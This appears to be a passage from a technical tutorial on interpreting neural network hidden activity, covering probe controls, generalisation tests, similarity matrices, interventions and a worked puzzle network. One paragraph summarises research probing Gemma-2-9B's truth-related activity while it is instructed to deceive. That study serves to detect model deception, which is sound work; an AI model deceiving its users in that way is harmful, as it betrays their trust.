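Testing a probe on inputs it wasn't fitted to matters even when the probe is linear. In a layer with 100 units, a linear probe can fit any two-category labelling of 101 points, even a random one, except in special arrangements such as three points on a line. The test is weaker when the held-out inputs are nearly identical to those used for fitting. For example, if the inputs are images of a disc that moves in tiny steps, a random split puts almost the same image in the fitting and test sets, so it is safer to hold out a whole range of positions.

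The raw-input control can show that a hidden layer has not made a property easier to read, even when a linear probe on that layer recovers the property almost perfectly. For example, when the images show white discs of fixed size and brightness on a black background, multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding up the products gives a number proportional to the disc's horizontal position. A linear probe on the pixels therefore recovers position almost perfectly too. If brightness varies from image to image, the sum no longer gives the position, and a hidden layer could make position easier to read.

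Linear probes can also score highly on untrained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to report the value of one of 32 binary inputs. A linear probe could read this value from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. High probe accuracy after training would therefore not show that the network had learned to represent the value.

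An ordinary shuffle of the labels can mislead when the label is related to something else. Suppose that discs on the right are usually brighter, so a probe can predict "right" from brightness alone. An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between label and brightness, so the real probe would easily beat one trained on the shuffled labels. Shuffling labels only among discs of equal brightness keeps that link and makes the comparison fairer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model states, whose labels depended partly on their position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles labels within each position and fits the control probes exactly like the real ones, with the same weight penalty. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat these controls.

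Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure a probe's capacity. They gave each word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe in Hewitt and Liang's experiment | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
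|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear probe can also memorise most of the random ones. Limiting its hidden layer to ten units improved selectivity, while dropout did not help consistently. Selectivity can also affect how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher partly because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

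For the disc images, a similar control would give each of 50 positions a random label and use several noisy images per position. The test images must come from the same 50 positions. Otherwise no probe can do better than chance on the random labels, and the control cannot reveal memorisation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that assigning one random tag to each word can produce a trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective and contradicted the paper's other evidence. The paper questions the assumption that hidden activity cannot contain information about a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description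 Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden activity, and reports that this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's size by hand. For a small network, a practical answer is to report accuracy for several probe sizes.

### Testing a probe on new conditions

Held-out inputs usually contain the same combinations of variables as the inputs used to fit the probe. A stricter test leaves out whole combinations, as Vafidis and colleagues did with one quadrant of the latent space. For example, one can fit a probe for "left or right" on discs in the lower half of the image and test it on discs in the upper half. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call each combination a condition. Cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a linear probe on conditions left out of the fit,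 averaged over the possible choices of those conditions.

Their parallelism score measures a related property without fitting a probe. It pairs each condition on one side of the label with a condition on the other side, and draws a vector between the two activities in each pair. The score is the average cosine between these vectors, using the pairing that gives the highest average. The table shows three possible arrangements of four conditions in a layer with three units.

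| | Rectangle | Twisted | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, low | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Right, low | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Left, high | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Right, high | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (5, 1, 0) |
| Accuracy, best linear probe for all four | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, fitted on low and tested on high | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Parallelism score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

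An ordinary linear probe can't distinguish these arrangements. In the twisted one, the third unit gives the correct answer for every disc, but a probe fitted on the low discs relies mostly on the first unit, whose meaning reverses for the high discs. In the slanted one, moving a disc from left to right changes the activity in the same way at both heights, so the parallelism score is perfect. But raising a disc also moves its activity along the first axis, so a probe fitted on the low discs classifies both high discs as "right". Bernardi and colleagues warn that a high parallelism score doesn't guarantee good generalisation. The score also ignores the shape of the noise around each condition.

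A network with two hidden layers of 100 units illustrates the difference between variables that can be read from a layer and variables that generalise. It learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Linear probes could read all 35 groupings from the second hidden layer with close to 100% accuracy, although the network was trained on only two. Cross-condition generalisation was significantly above chance only for those two.

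To find the chance level, Bernardi and colleagues moved the eight clusters to random positions while keeping their total variance and much of the shape of their noise. Probes can usually still read a grouping from these positions, but they don't generalise. A plain shuffle would remove the clusters altogether, so it would test a different hypothesis.

Their recordings from monkeys suggest that generalisation can also be more closely related to behaviour than ordinary probe accuracy is. The monkeys had to keep track of which of two sets of rules applied. When they made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy for the current rules was lower in all three brain areas studied, while ordinary probe accuracy was not significantly different. This is a correlation, and the monkeys had practised all the conditions, so the held-out ones were new only to the probe.

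### Similarity matrices

A similarity matrix contains the dot product between the hidden activities for every pair of inputs. Computing it requires no labels, and rotating the hidden space doesn't change it. If two layers have identical matrices for the same inputs, a rotation turns one set of points into the other, so any linear probe for one layer has an equally accurate counterpart for the other.

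However, networks with different similarity matrices can compute the same function. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU units that receive an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). Each unit responds most strongly to a preferred angle, and the preferred angles are 90° apart. If they are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, inputs at those four angles each activate a single unit, so the similarity between neighbouring inputs is 0. If every preferred angle shifts by 45°, each of those inputs activates two units at 0.71. Neighbouring inputs then share one active unit, so their similarity is 0.5.

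Both layers can still classify angles into upper and lower halves using the same logit, sin θ. The first computes it as h₂ − h₄ and the second as 0.71(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that stochastic gradient descent can make such preferred angles drift during training. A similarity matrix can therefore change over time even while the network computes the same function.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues for a connection from representational to functional similarity. It defines representational similarity as functional similarity on the task of reconstructing the input, and shows that this guarantees functional similarity on every task that depends only on the input. The guarantee covers what a readout could extract from two layers, but the outputs of two networks can still differ because their readouts may use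 different parts of the same activity. Braun and colleagues also found similar hidden activity in networks with different functions. They add that neither robustness to input noise nor good generalisation forces the hidden activity to reflect the task.

### Counting pieces, loops and links

Topological summaries count features that survive stretching and bending, such as separate pieces and loops. A common method links all points closer than a chosen distance, fills in every triangle whose corners are all linked, and counts the features. It repeats this as the distance grows. Features that last over a wide range of distances are more likely to be real. For example, 12 points evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1 join into one loop at a distance of 0.52, and the loop fills in at 1.73. One stray point at the centre would make it fill in at 1 instead.

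Counting pieces and loops describes the shape of the activity without requiring a flat surface or a list of variables. A disc inside a ring has two pieces and one loop. If a layer lifts the disc out of the plane of the ring, these counts stay the same, but a flat cut can now separate the two categories, so the counts can't show whether a linear readout would work.

Counts of pieces and loops also leave out how the pieces fit together. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, consider two rings linked like those in a chain, each with its own label. Linked rings have the same number of pieces and loops as separate ones. But the paper proves that if the linked rings lie in three dimensions, no ReLU network whose layers have at most three units can classify them perfectly, however deep it is. Such layers can merge pieces and fill holes, but they can't unlink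 the rings without making them intersect. Wider layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove this limit.

Ren and Lim also estimated the linking between pairs of CIFAR-10 categories. Pairs with stronger estimated linking tended to be harder for the more limited architectures. With realistic data, these estimates depend on how a finite set of points is connected into curves, so they are better as a supplement to probes than as a replacement.

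### When the largest directions are not the most important

Many of these methods give more weight to directions with more variance, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that variance can be a poor guide to what a network computes. They draw on the 2024 experiments with 32 binary inputs, in which the network had to report both the value of one input and a harder feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature.

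A layer with two units shows how this distorts similarity matrices. Let a and b be independent labels with values 1 and −1, and let h₁ = 3a and h₂ = b. The signs of the two units give both labels without error, but a accounts for 90% of the variance. The similarity between two inputs is 9aa′ + bb′, where a′ and b′ are the second input's labels. Over all pairs, including each input with itself, these similarities have a correlation of 0.99 with those from a network that represents only a, and 0.11 with those from a network that represents only b. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one.

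Part of the imbalance arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features can also have several incompatible codes. XOR of x and y, each 0 or 1, can be computed as "x or y" minus "x and y", which puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) at the same hidden point. It can also be computed as "x but not y" plus "y but not x", which puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) together. No map can convert one code into the other, because each merges inputs that the other keeps apart. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted all the activity related to its inputs, the gap disappeared.

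Many directions contain only noise, so giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) also doubt that interventions are enough on their own, because researchers often use the same variance-based tools to choose what to edit. They recommend describing the network's behaviour as fully as possible and checking that the proposed features account for all of it.

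The objection applies more to some classifiers than to others. In Yadav's ResNet-18, the nine directions with the most variance were almost enough to classify inputs into ten categories, as one would expect in a network near neural collapse. The risk is greater when a network learns several labels of unequal difficulty. For the last hidden layer, an experimenter can reduce this risk by first examining the differences between readout vectors, v_i − v_K, even if activity varies little along them.

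Earlier layers have no such shortcut. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites experiments in which a probe's accuracy did not correspond to how much the decoded information mattered for behaviour. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives an example in which the layers with the clearest category structure were not those where editing that structure had the largest effect.

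### A procedure for a small network

Someone with the hidden activities, the labels and perhaps the latent variables could proceed as follows:

1. Save the activities for the same inputs from several trained seeds and their untrained copies. Before fitting anything, set aside some inputs at random and some whole combinations of variables.
2. Plot the leading principal components, coloured by each label and each known latent variable. Record the distances between class means, the spread within categories and the participation ratio.
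3. Fit a linear probe for each label and variable. Compare its held-out score with the scores for the raw input, the untrained copies and shuffled labels.
4. If the linear probe fails, try a quadratic or small nonlinear probe. Report how the score changes with its size, and fit it to the raw input too.
5. Test the successful linear probes on the combinations set aside in step 1.
6. In the last hidden layer, measure which variables change the activity along the differences between readout vectors, including directions with little variance.
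7. If the latent variables are unknown, use intrinsic dimension, similarity matrices and counts of pieces and loops to suggest candidates. Then generate or select inputs that vary one candidate at a time, and return to step 3.
8. Describe each result as what a given probe can read, and use an intervention to test whether the network uses it.

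## Testing whether the network uses the structure: a worked case

A probe can predict a disc's height from a unit that doesn't affect the network's answers, because fitting the probe uses only the hidden activity and the height, not the later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a probe may also rely on a correlated property, such as a word's frequency when the probe is meant to detect its part of speech. To find out what the network uses, an experimenter has to change the hidden activity and run the rest of the network on the result.

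### Three ways to edit hidden activity

Let h be the activity for one input and Ph the part of it that lies along the direction, or in the plane, under test. Three kinds of edit are common:

- Ablation gives every input the same value in the plane, usually the average: h′ = h − Ph + Ph̄, where h̄ is the average activity. Some experimenters use zero instead.
- Replacement, also called activation patching, inserts the value from another input: h′ = h − Ph + Ph_other.
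- Movement adds a chosen amount a of a direction u: h′ = h + au. Repeating this for many values of a shows where the answer changes.

The three-unit layer with readout vectors (1, 2, 0) and (−1, 2, 0) shows the effect of each intervention. At h = (0.5, 3, 7), the first category has a probability of 0.73. Ablating unit 3 by setting it to its average leaves the probability at 0.73, whatever that average is. Replacing unit 1's activity with 2, its value on another input, raises the probability to 0.98. Lowering unit 1 from 0.5 gradually reduces the probability, which crosses one half when the unit reaches 0.

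Ablation tests whether the network can answer correctly without the information, while replacement and movement test whether changing the information is enough to change the answer. These tests can give different results. For example, if two units both carry the label and the readout adds them, ablating either one leaves every answer correct, even though the network uses both.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied ablation to a language model, removing properties such as part of speech from the hidden activity and measuring how the model's word predictions changed. High probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used that property for prediction.

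### A network with one feature that linear probes miss

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* is small enough to follow from start to finish. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a network to answer eight yes/no questions about a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a person's name. In one hidden layer, seven of the eight features each have a single direction. Entrants had to find the eighth feature and explain how the layer represents it.

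The network starts with a fixed sentence encoder, which turns the text into 384 numbers. Five further layers with ReLU units turn these into eight logits. Each logit gives a separate probability, since a text can mention both a food and a country. The layer studied here has 64 units.

The entrant who won second prize fitted linear probes to this layer with ten different seeds. The probes scored between about 0.97 and 1.00 on seven features but only about 0.445 on "country". Reversing every answer of the country probe would make only about 55.5% of them right. The network classified country with an accuracy of 0.964, and it computes that answer entirely from these 64 activities, so the layer must contain the information in another form.

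Principal component analysis did not reveal it, because the other seven features also spread the activity. The runner-up therefore fitted a nonlinear probe restricted to k dimensions. With k = 2, it reached 0.973, slightly more than the 0.967 of a nonlinear probe on all 64 units. The probe's two learned axes met at 61° and had unequal lengths, which would distort distances, so the runner-up replaced them with perpendicular axes of equal length.

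In the corrected plane, sentences that mention a country form four small clusters near the centre, and the others lie farther out. This is close to the disc-in-ring shape that a linear probe cannot separate. Direction from the centre predicts whether a sentence mentions a food (0.983) and whether its sentiment is positive (0.980), but not whether it mentions a country (0.463), which depends on distance from the centre. Even with k = 1 the probe reached 0.947, because sentences that mention a country occupy the middle of the line.

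### Checks on the plane

Up to this point the evidence came only from probes. The runner-up then edited the activities and measured how the network's own outputs changed.

| Check | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Place activities all over the plane and keep the other 62 dimensions fixed | The network answers "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" outside it | The boundary exists only in the probe |
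| Move sentences without a country inward | 82.1% of country predictions flip | Distance is readable but has no effect |
| Move sentences with a country outward | 99.2% flip | Any edit pushes the network towards "country" |
| Record the other seven outputs during these moves | They change in 0.6–1.2% of cases | The edits disrupt the whole network |
| Calculate the gradient of the country logit for each sentence | 97.3% of the variation lies in two dimensions | The answer depends on many directions |
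| Compare the probe's plane with the gradient's plane | Overlap of 0.757, against about 0.18 for random planes | The probe found an unrelated plane |
| Give every sentence the average position in the probe's plane | Country accuracy falls to 0.501, and the other features lose at most about two percentage points | The network can fall back on a second copy |

Inward moves may flip fewer predictions because they have to end inside a bounded region, whereas outward moves can go as far as necessary.

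The gradient check needs neither a probe nor the correct labels. A gradient gives the rate at which the logit changes with each unit's activity. For a linear logit w·h, the gradient is w for every sentence, so all the gradients lie along one line. For a logit such as 2 − h₁² − h₂², which is highest at the centre, the gradient is (−2h₁, −2h₂). This points towards the centre from every side, so the gradients of different sentences span a plane. If the network responds to distance from a centre, its gradients should therefore span two dimensions.

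An overlap of 1 would mean identical planes. The chance value of 0.18 matches the root mean square of the cosines of the two angles between random planes. If this was the measure, 0.757 corresponds to a typical angle of about 41°, so the planes are related but far from identical. This is possibly because the gradient also includes directions in which the activity hardly ever varies, which would not help a probe. The comparison also helped explain differences between probes. The best ones overlapped the gradient plane by 0.68 to 0.76, while weaker ones scored about 0.33, which suggests that their projections showed the shape at a tilt.

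The ablation result is strong, but it might miss a weak second copy of the country information elsewhere in the layer. The average position presumably lies near the centre, where the network favours "country", and a weak copy might not be enough to change that answer. Accuracy would then stay at about 0.5, because about half the sentences mention a country. Comparing the country logits of the two groups of sentences after ablation would be a more sensitive test.

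A probe can read both food and sentiment from direction in the plane with about 98% accuracy, yet removing the plane in the same ablation hardly affected the network's answers about them. The network must be able to get both from elsewhere in the layer. A plane can therefore contain three readable features even when the network depends on it for only one.

### How the linear copy disappears and returns

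A linear probe on the units' weighted sums before the ReLU step predicts country well. Almost all of the signal is in 53 units whose sums are negative for nearly every sentence. A linear probe on those 53 sums scores 0.981, while one on the other 11 scores 0.476.

Suppose such a unit has a sum of −1 for sentences that mention a country and −3 for the rest. A threshold of −2 separates the two groups, but ReLU turns both values into 0. Across the 53 units, this erases the linear copy in a single step.

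The radial copy survives because it does not depend on those units. Classifying sentences by distance from the centre gives 0.931 accuracy before ReLU and 0.948 after it, so ReLU did not create the shape. The weighted sums are a linear function of the previous layer's activity, and a linear map cannot produce a new nonlinear relationship, so the previous layer must already have contained both copies.

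The next layer makes country linearly readable again. Its 16 most important units for country all work in roughly the same way. Each has a line across the plane, and its activation is zero on the side nearer the centre and grows with distance from the line on the other side. The lines face outward in different directions, so the sum of the activations approximates distance from the centre.

Four units are enough for the disc of radius 1 inside a ring of radius 2:

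ReLU(h₁ − 1), ReLU(−h₁ − 1), ReLU(h₂ − 1), ReLU(−h₂ − 1).

All four are zero everywhere on the disc. On the ring, their sum is 1 at (2, 0), 0.83 at (1.41, 1.41) and never less than 0.73. A linear readout with a threshold of 0.4 separates the two categories without error. In the puzzle network, the lines are unevenly spaced around the centre, and the boundary is an ellipse instead of a circle.

Another entrant found the same sequence with linear probes. Their accuracy for country was 0.99 in the layer before the 64-unit layer, 0.43 in that layer and 0.96 in the layer after it. Someone who probed only the 64-unit layer might have concluded that the network had lost the information there.

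### Are one axis and two dimensions in conflict?

A different solution describes country with one axis instead of a plane. The entrant first tested whether country was a combination of two other labels by comparing the country label with the XOR, AND and OR of each of the 21 pairs of the other seven features. The best of these 63 combinations matched it 51.2% of the time, so country is a separate feature.

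The entrant then fitted a quadratic probe to the first eight principal components and got an AUC of 0.973. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sentence with a country gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sentence without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The eigenvectors of the probe's matrix of quadratic terms give the axes along which squared distance affects the score. One eigenvalue, −8.47, was more than three times as large in magnitude as the next. Its axis was about 29° from the direction for food (cosine 0.87).

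The square of a sentence's position on the food direction alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. This suggests that the sign of the position indicates food and its closeness to zero indicates country. A correlation between the labels can't explain the overlap, because each of the four combinations of food and country occurred between 365 and 386 times among 1,500 sentences.

A simplified version of the layout shows how both descriptions can be right. Sentences with a country are at (±1, ±0.5), and the others are at (±3, ±1.5). The sign of the first coordinate gives food, and the sign of the second gives sentiment. Distance from the centre is 1.1 for sentences with a country and 3.4 for the others. The square of the first coordinate is 1 and 9 respectively, so either number is enough to tell whether a sentence has a country.

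The layout also explains why another entrant described country as an XOR with food. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1 for food and −1 for no food makes it 1 with a country and 3 without, so a linear probe can separate the two cases. In the real layer, a similar step raised a linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93. This doesn't contradict the failed search for label combinations, because here food combines with a position in the layer, not with another label.

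The accounts therefore agree on how to read country, but they could still differ on what the network uses. If the country logit depended only on the food axis, every gradient would lie along that axis. Two dimensions account for 97.3% of the variation, but that figure doesn't show how the variation divides between them. The entrant who described an XOR also reported that replacing a single coordinate flips the network's outputs, so one axis can be enough to change an answer, though the other may still contribute. Moving sentences along the second axis while keeping their food coordinate fixed would help show whether it does.

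These results come from forum posts about one network. Several people found the same feature and nested arrangement, which makes a simple mistake unlikely, but they all analysed the same weights. BlueDot built the puzzle around an unusual feature and notes that most networks represent features linearly. The case shows that a network can use such a code and how to check for it, but it is not evidence that ordinary training often produces one.

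Edits can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines this problem for edits that replace activity along a chosen direction or in a larger subspace. Suppose that unit 1 is 1 or −1 depending on the label but has no readout weight, and that unit 2 has a large readout weight but is 0 for every input. The direction (1, 1) predicts the label because unit 1 contributes to it. If we take an input with activity (−1, 0) and replace its component along (1, 1) with that of an input with activity (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). Unit 2 is now 1, so the output changes, although neither unit influences the output on ordinary inputs.

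This is a concern in the puzzle network because 53 units are almost always off. An edit that gives these units values they never normally take could change the output for the wrong reason. Checking that edited activities stay close to natural ones would help rule this out.

### When a readable shape has no effect

A follow-up experiment with the same network design produced the opposite result, a shape that was easy to read but had almost no effect. An entrant who received an honourable mention reserved three of the 64 units for a shape chosen in advance. Extra training terms pulled sentences that mentioned a country onto one sphere and all others onto a larger sphere around it.

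The training terms worked, and distance from the centre in these three units predicted country with an AUC of 0.9998. The entrant then replaced the three activities with points from the inner or outer sphere and left the other 61 unchanged. Switching between the spheres changed the country logit by only 0.0188 on average. For a sentence at even odds, this changes the probability by about half a percentage point. A second shape, a tube wound into a helix, gave an AUC of 0.9996 and a logit change of 0.0389.

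This happened because the later layers already had a good source of information about country in the other 61 units. A linear probe could read country from those units too, with an AUC of 0.9998. The extra training terms rewarded the three units for taking the right shape, but didn't reward the later layers for responding to it.

Unused structure can also arise without anyone imposing a shape. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count the objects in images containing one to ten of them. The network divides an image into patches, each with its own hidden activity, and collects information from them in a separate summary activity that feeds the readout. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activity with one from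 an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. The architecture partly guarantees this, because information in a patch can't affect the output once the summary has stopped collecting it.

In the middle layers, by contrast, probes recovered the count poorly from the activity at an object's patch, yet replacing that activity could change the answer. Huang and Chang took the activity for one object from an image with two objects and inserted it at the same place in an image that contained only that object. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2. With larger counts, the answer often moved only part of the way. So a low probe score doesn't show that the activity is irrelevant, either.

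*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between a probe and a gradient in a language model. The probe reads truth-related information from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judges factual statements under an instruction to deceive. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates the model's activity as a sum of a few of the 16,384 directions it has learned. The paper ranks these directions once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to them. The top 200 of each ranking have only 22 directions in common, which is still more than the two to three expected by chance.

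When Tiwari and colleagues ablated directions that ranked highly on both lists, between 13% and 27% of the answers flipped, depending on how many directions they removed. Ablating directions that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The advantage was smaller when they made the rankings on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Directions that matter to a probe can thus have some effect on the model, but alignment with the probe is a poor guide to which directions have the most.

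### Interventions on curved representations in larger models

Curvature affects how an experimenter should move a point. In the puzzle network's plane, two sentences without a country, one that mentions a food and one that doesn't, can lie on opposite sides of the centre. A straight path between them crosses the region where the network outputs "country", although neither sentence has that label.

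Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a similar effect in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activities for the seven possible answers lie in order around a loop. The researchers then replaced the activity with points along a path from one day to another. The answer passed through the days in between when the path followed the loop, but jumped between days that are not neighbours when the path was straight.

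They also measured how far the output probabilities deviated from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. The total deviation was 0.34 for curved paths between weekdays and 0.93 for straight ones. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), curved paths had lower deviation by an average factor of 2.8. Some advantage is expected because the curved path passes through the average activities for the intermediate answers.

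A reverse test avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues began with a smooth path of output probabilities and searched for hidden activities that would produce it. For weekdays, the activities they found matched the curved path with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curved path and 0.24 for the straight line.

The same researchers trained a smaller network to predict the next image of a car in a valley. Moving its 64-number image code along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while moving the code along a straight path made the car look blurred or ambiguous. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* reports that some straight paths cross the activity for a different position, which makes the car jump there. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related result for language models that predict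 values from a distribution. Straight-line edits pushed the predictions far from the intended distribution, while edits along the curve kept them closer.

A linear probe can score highly even when the activity follows such a curve rather than one straight direction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The average activities for counts of 1 to 150 characters since the last line break formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe could still read the count with an R² of 0.985.

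Ablating the subspace that contained the curve had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activity for the current count with the average for other counts. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change the model's line-breaking behaviour.
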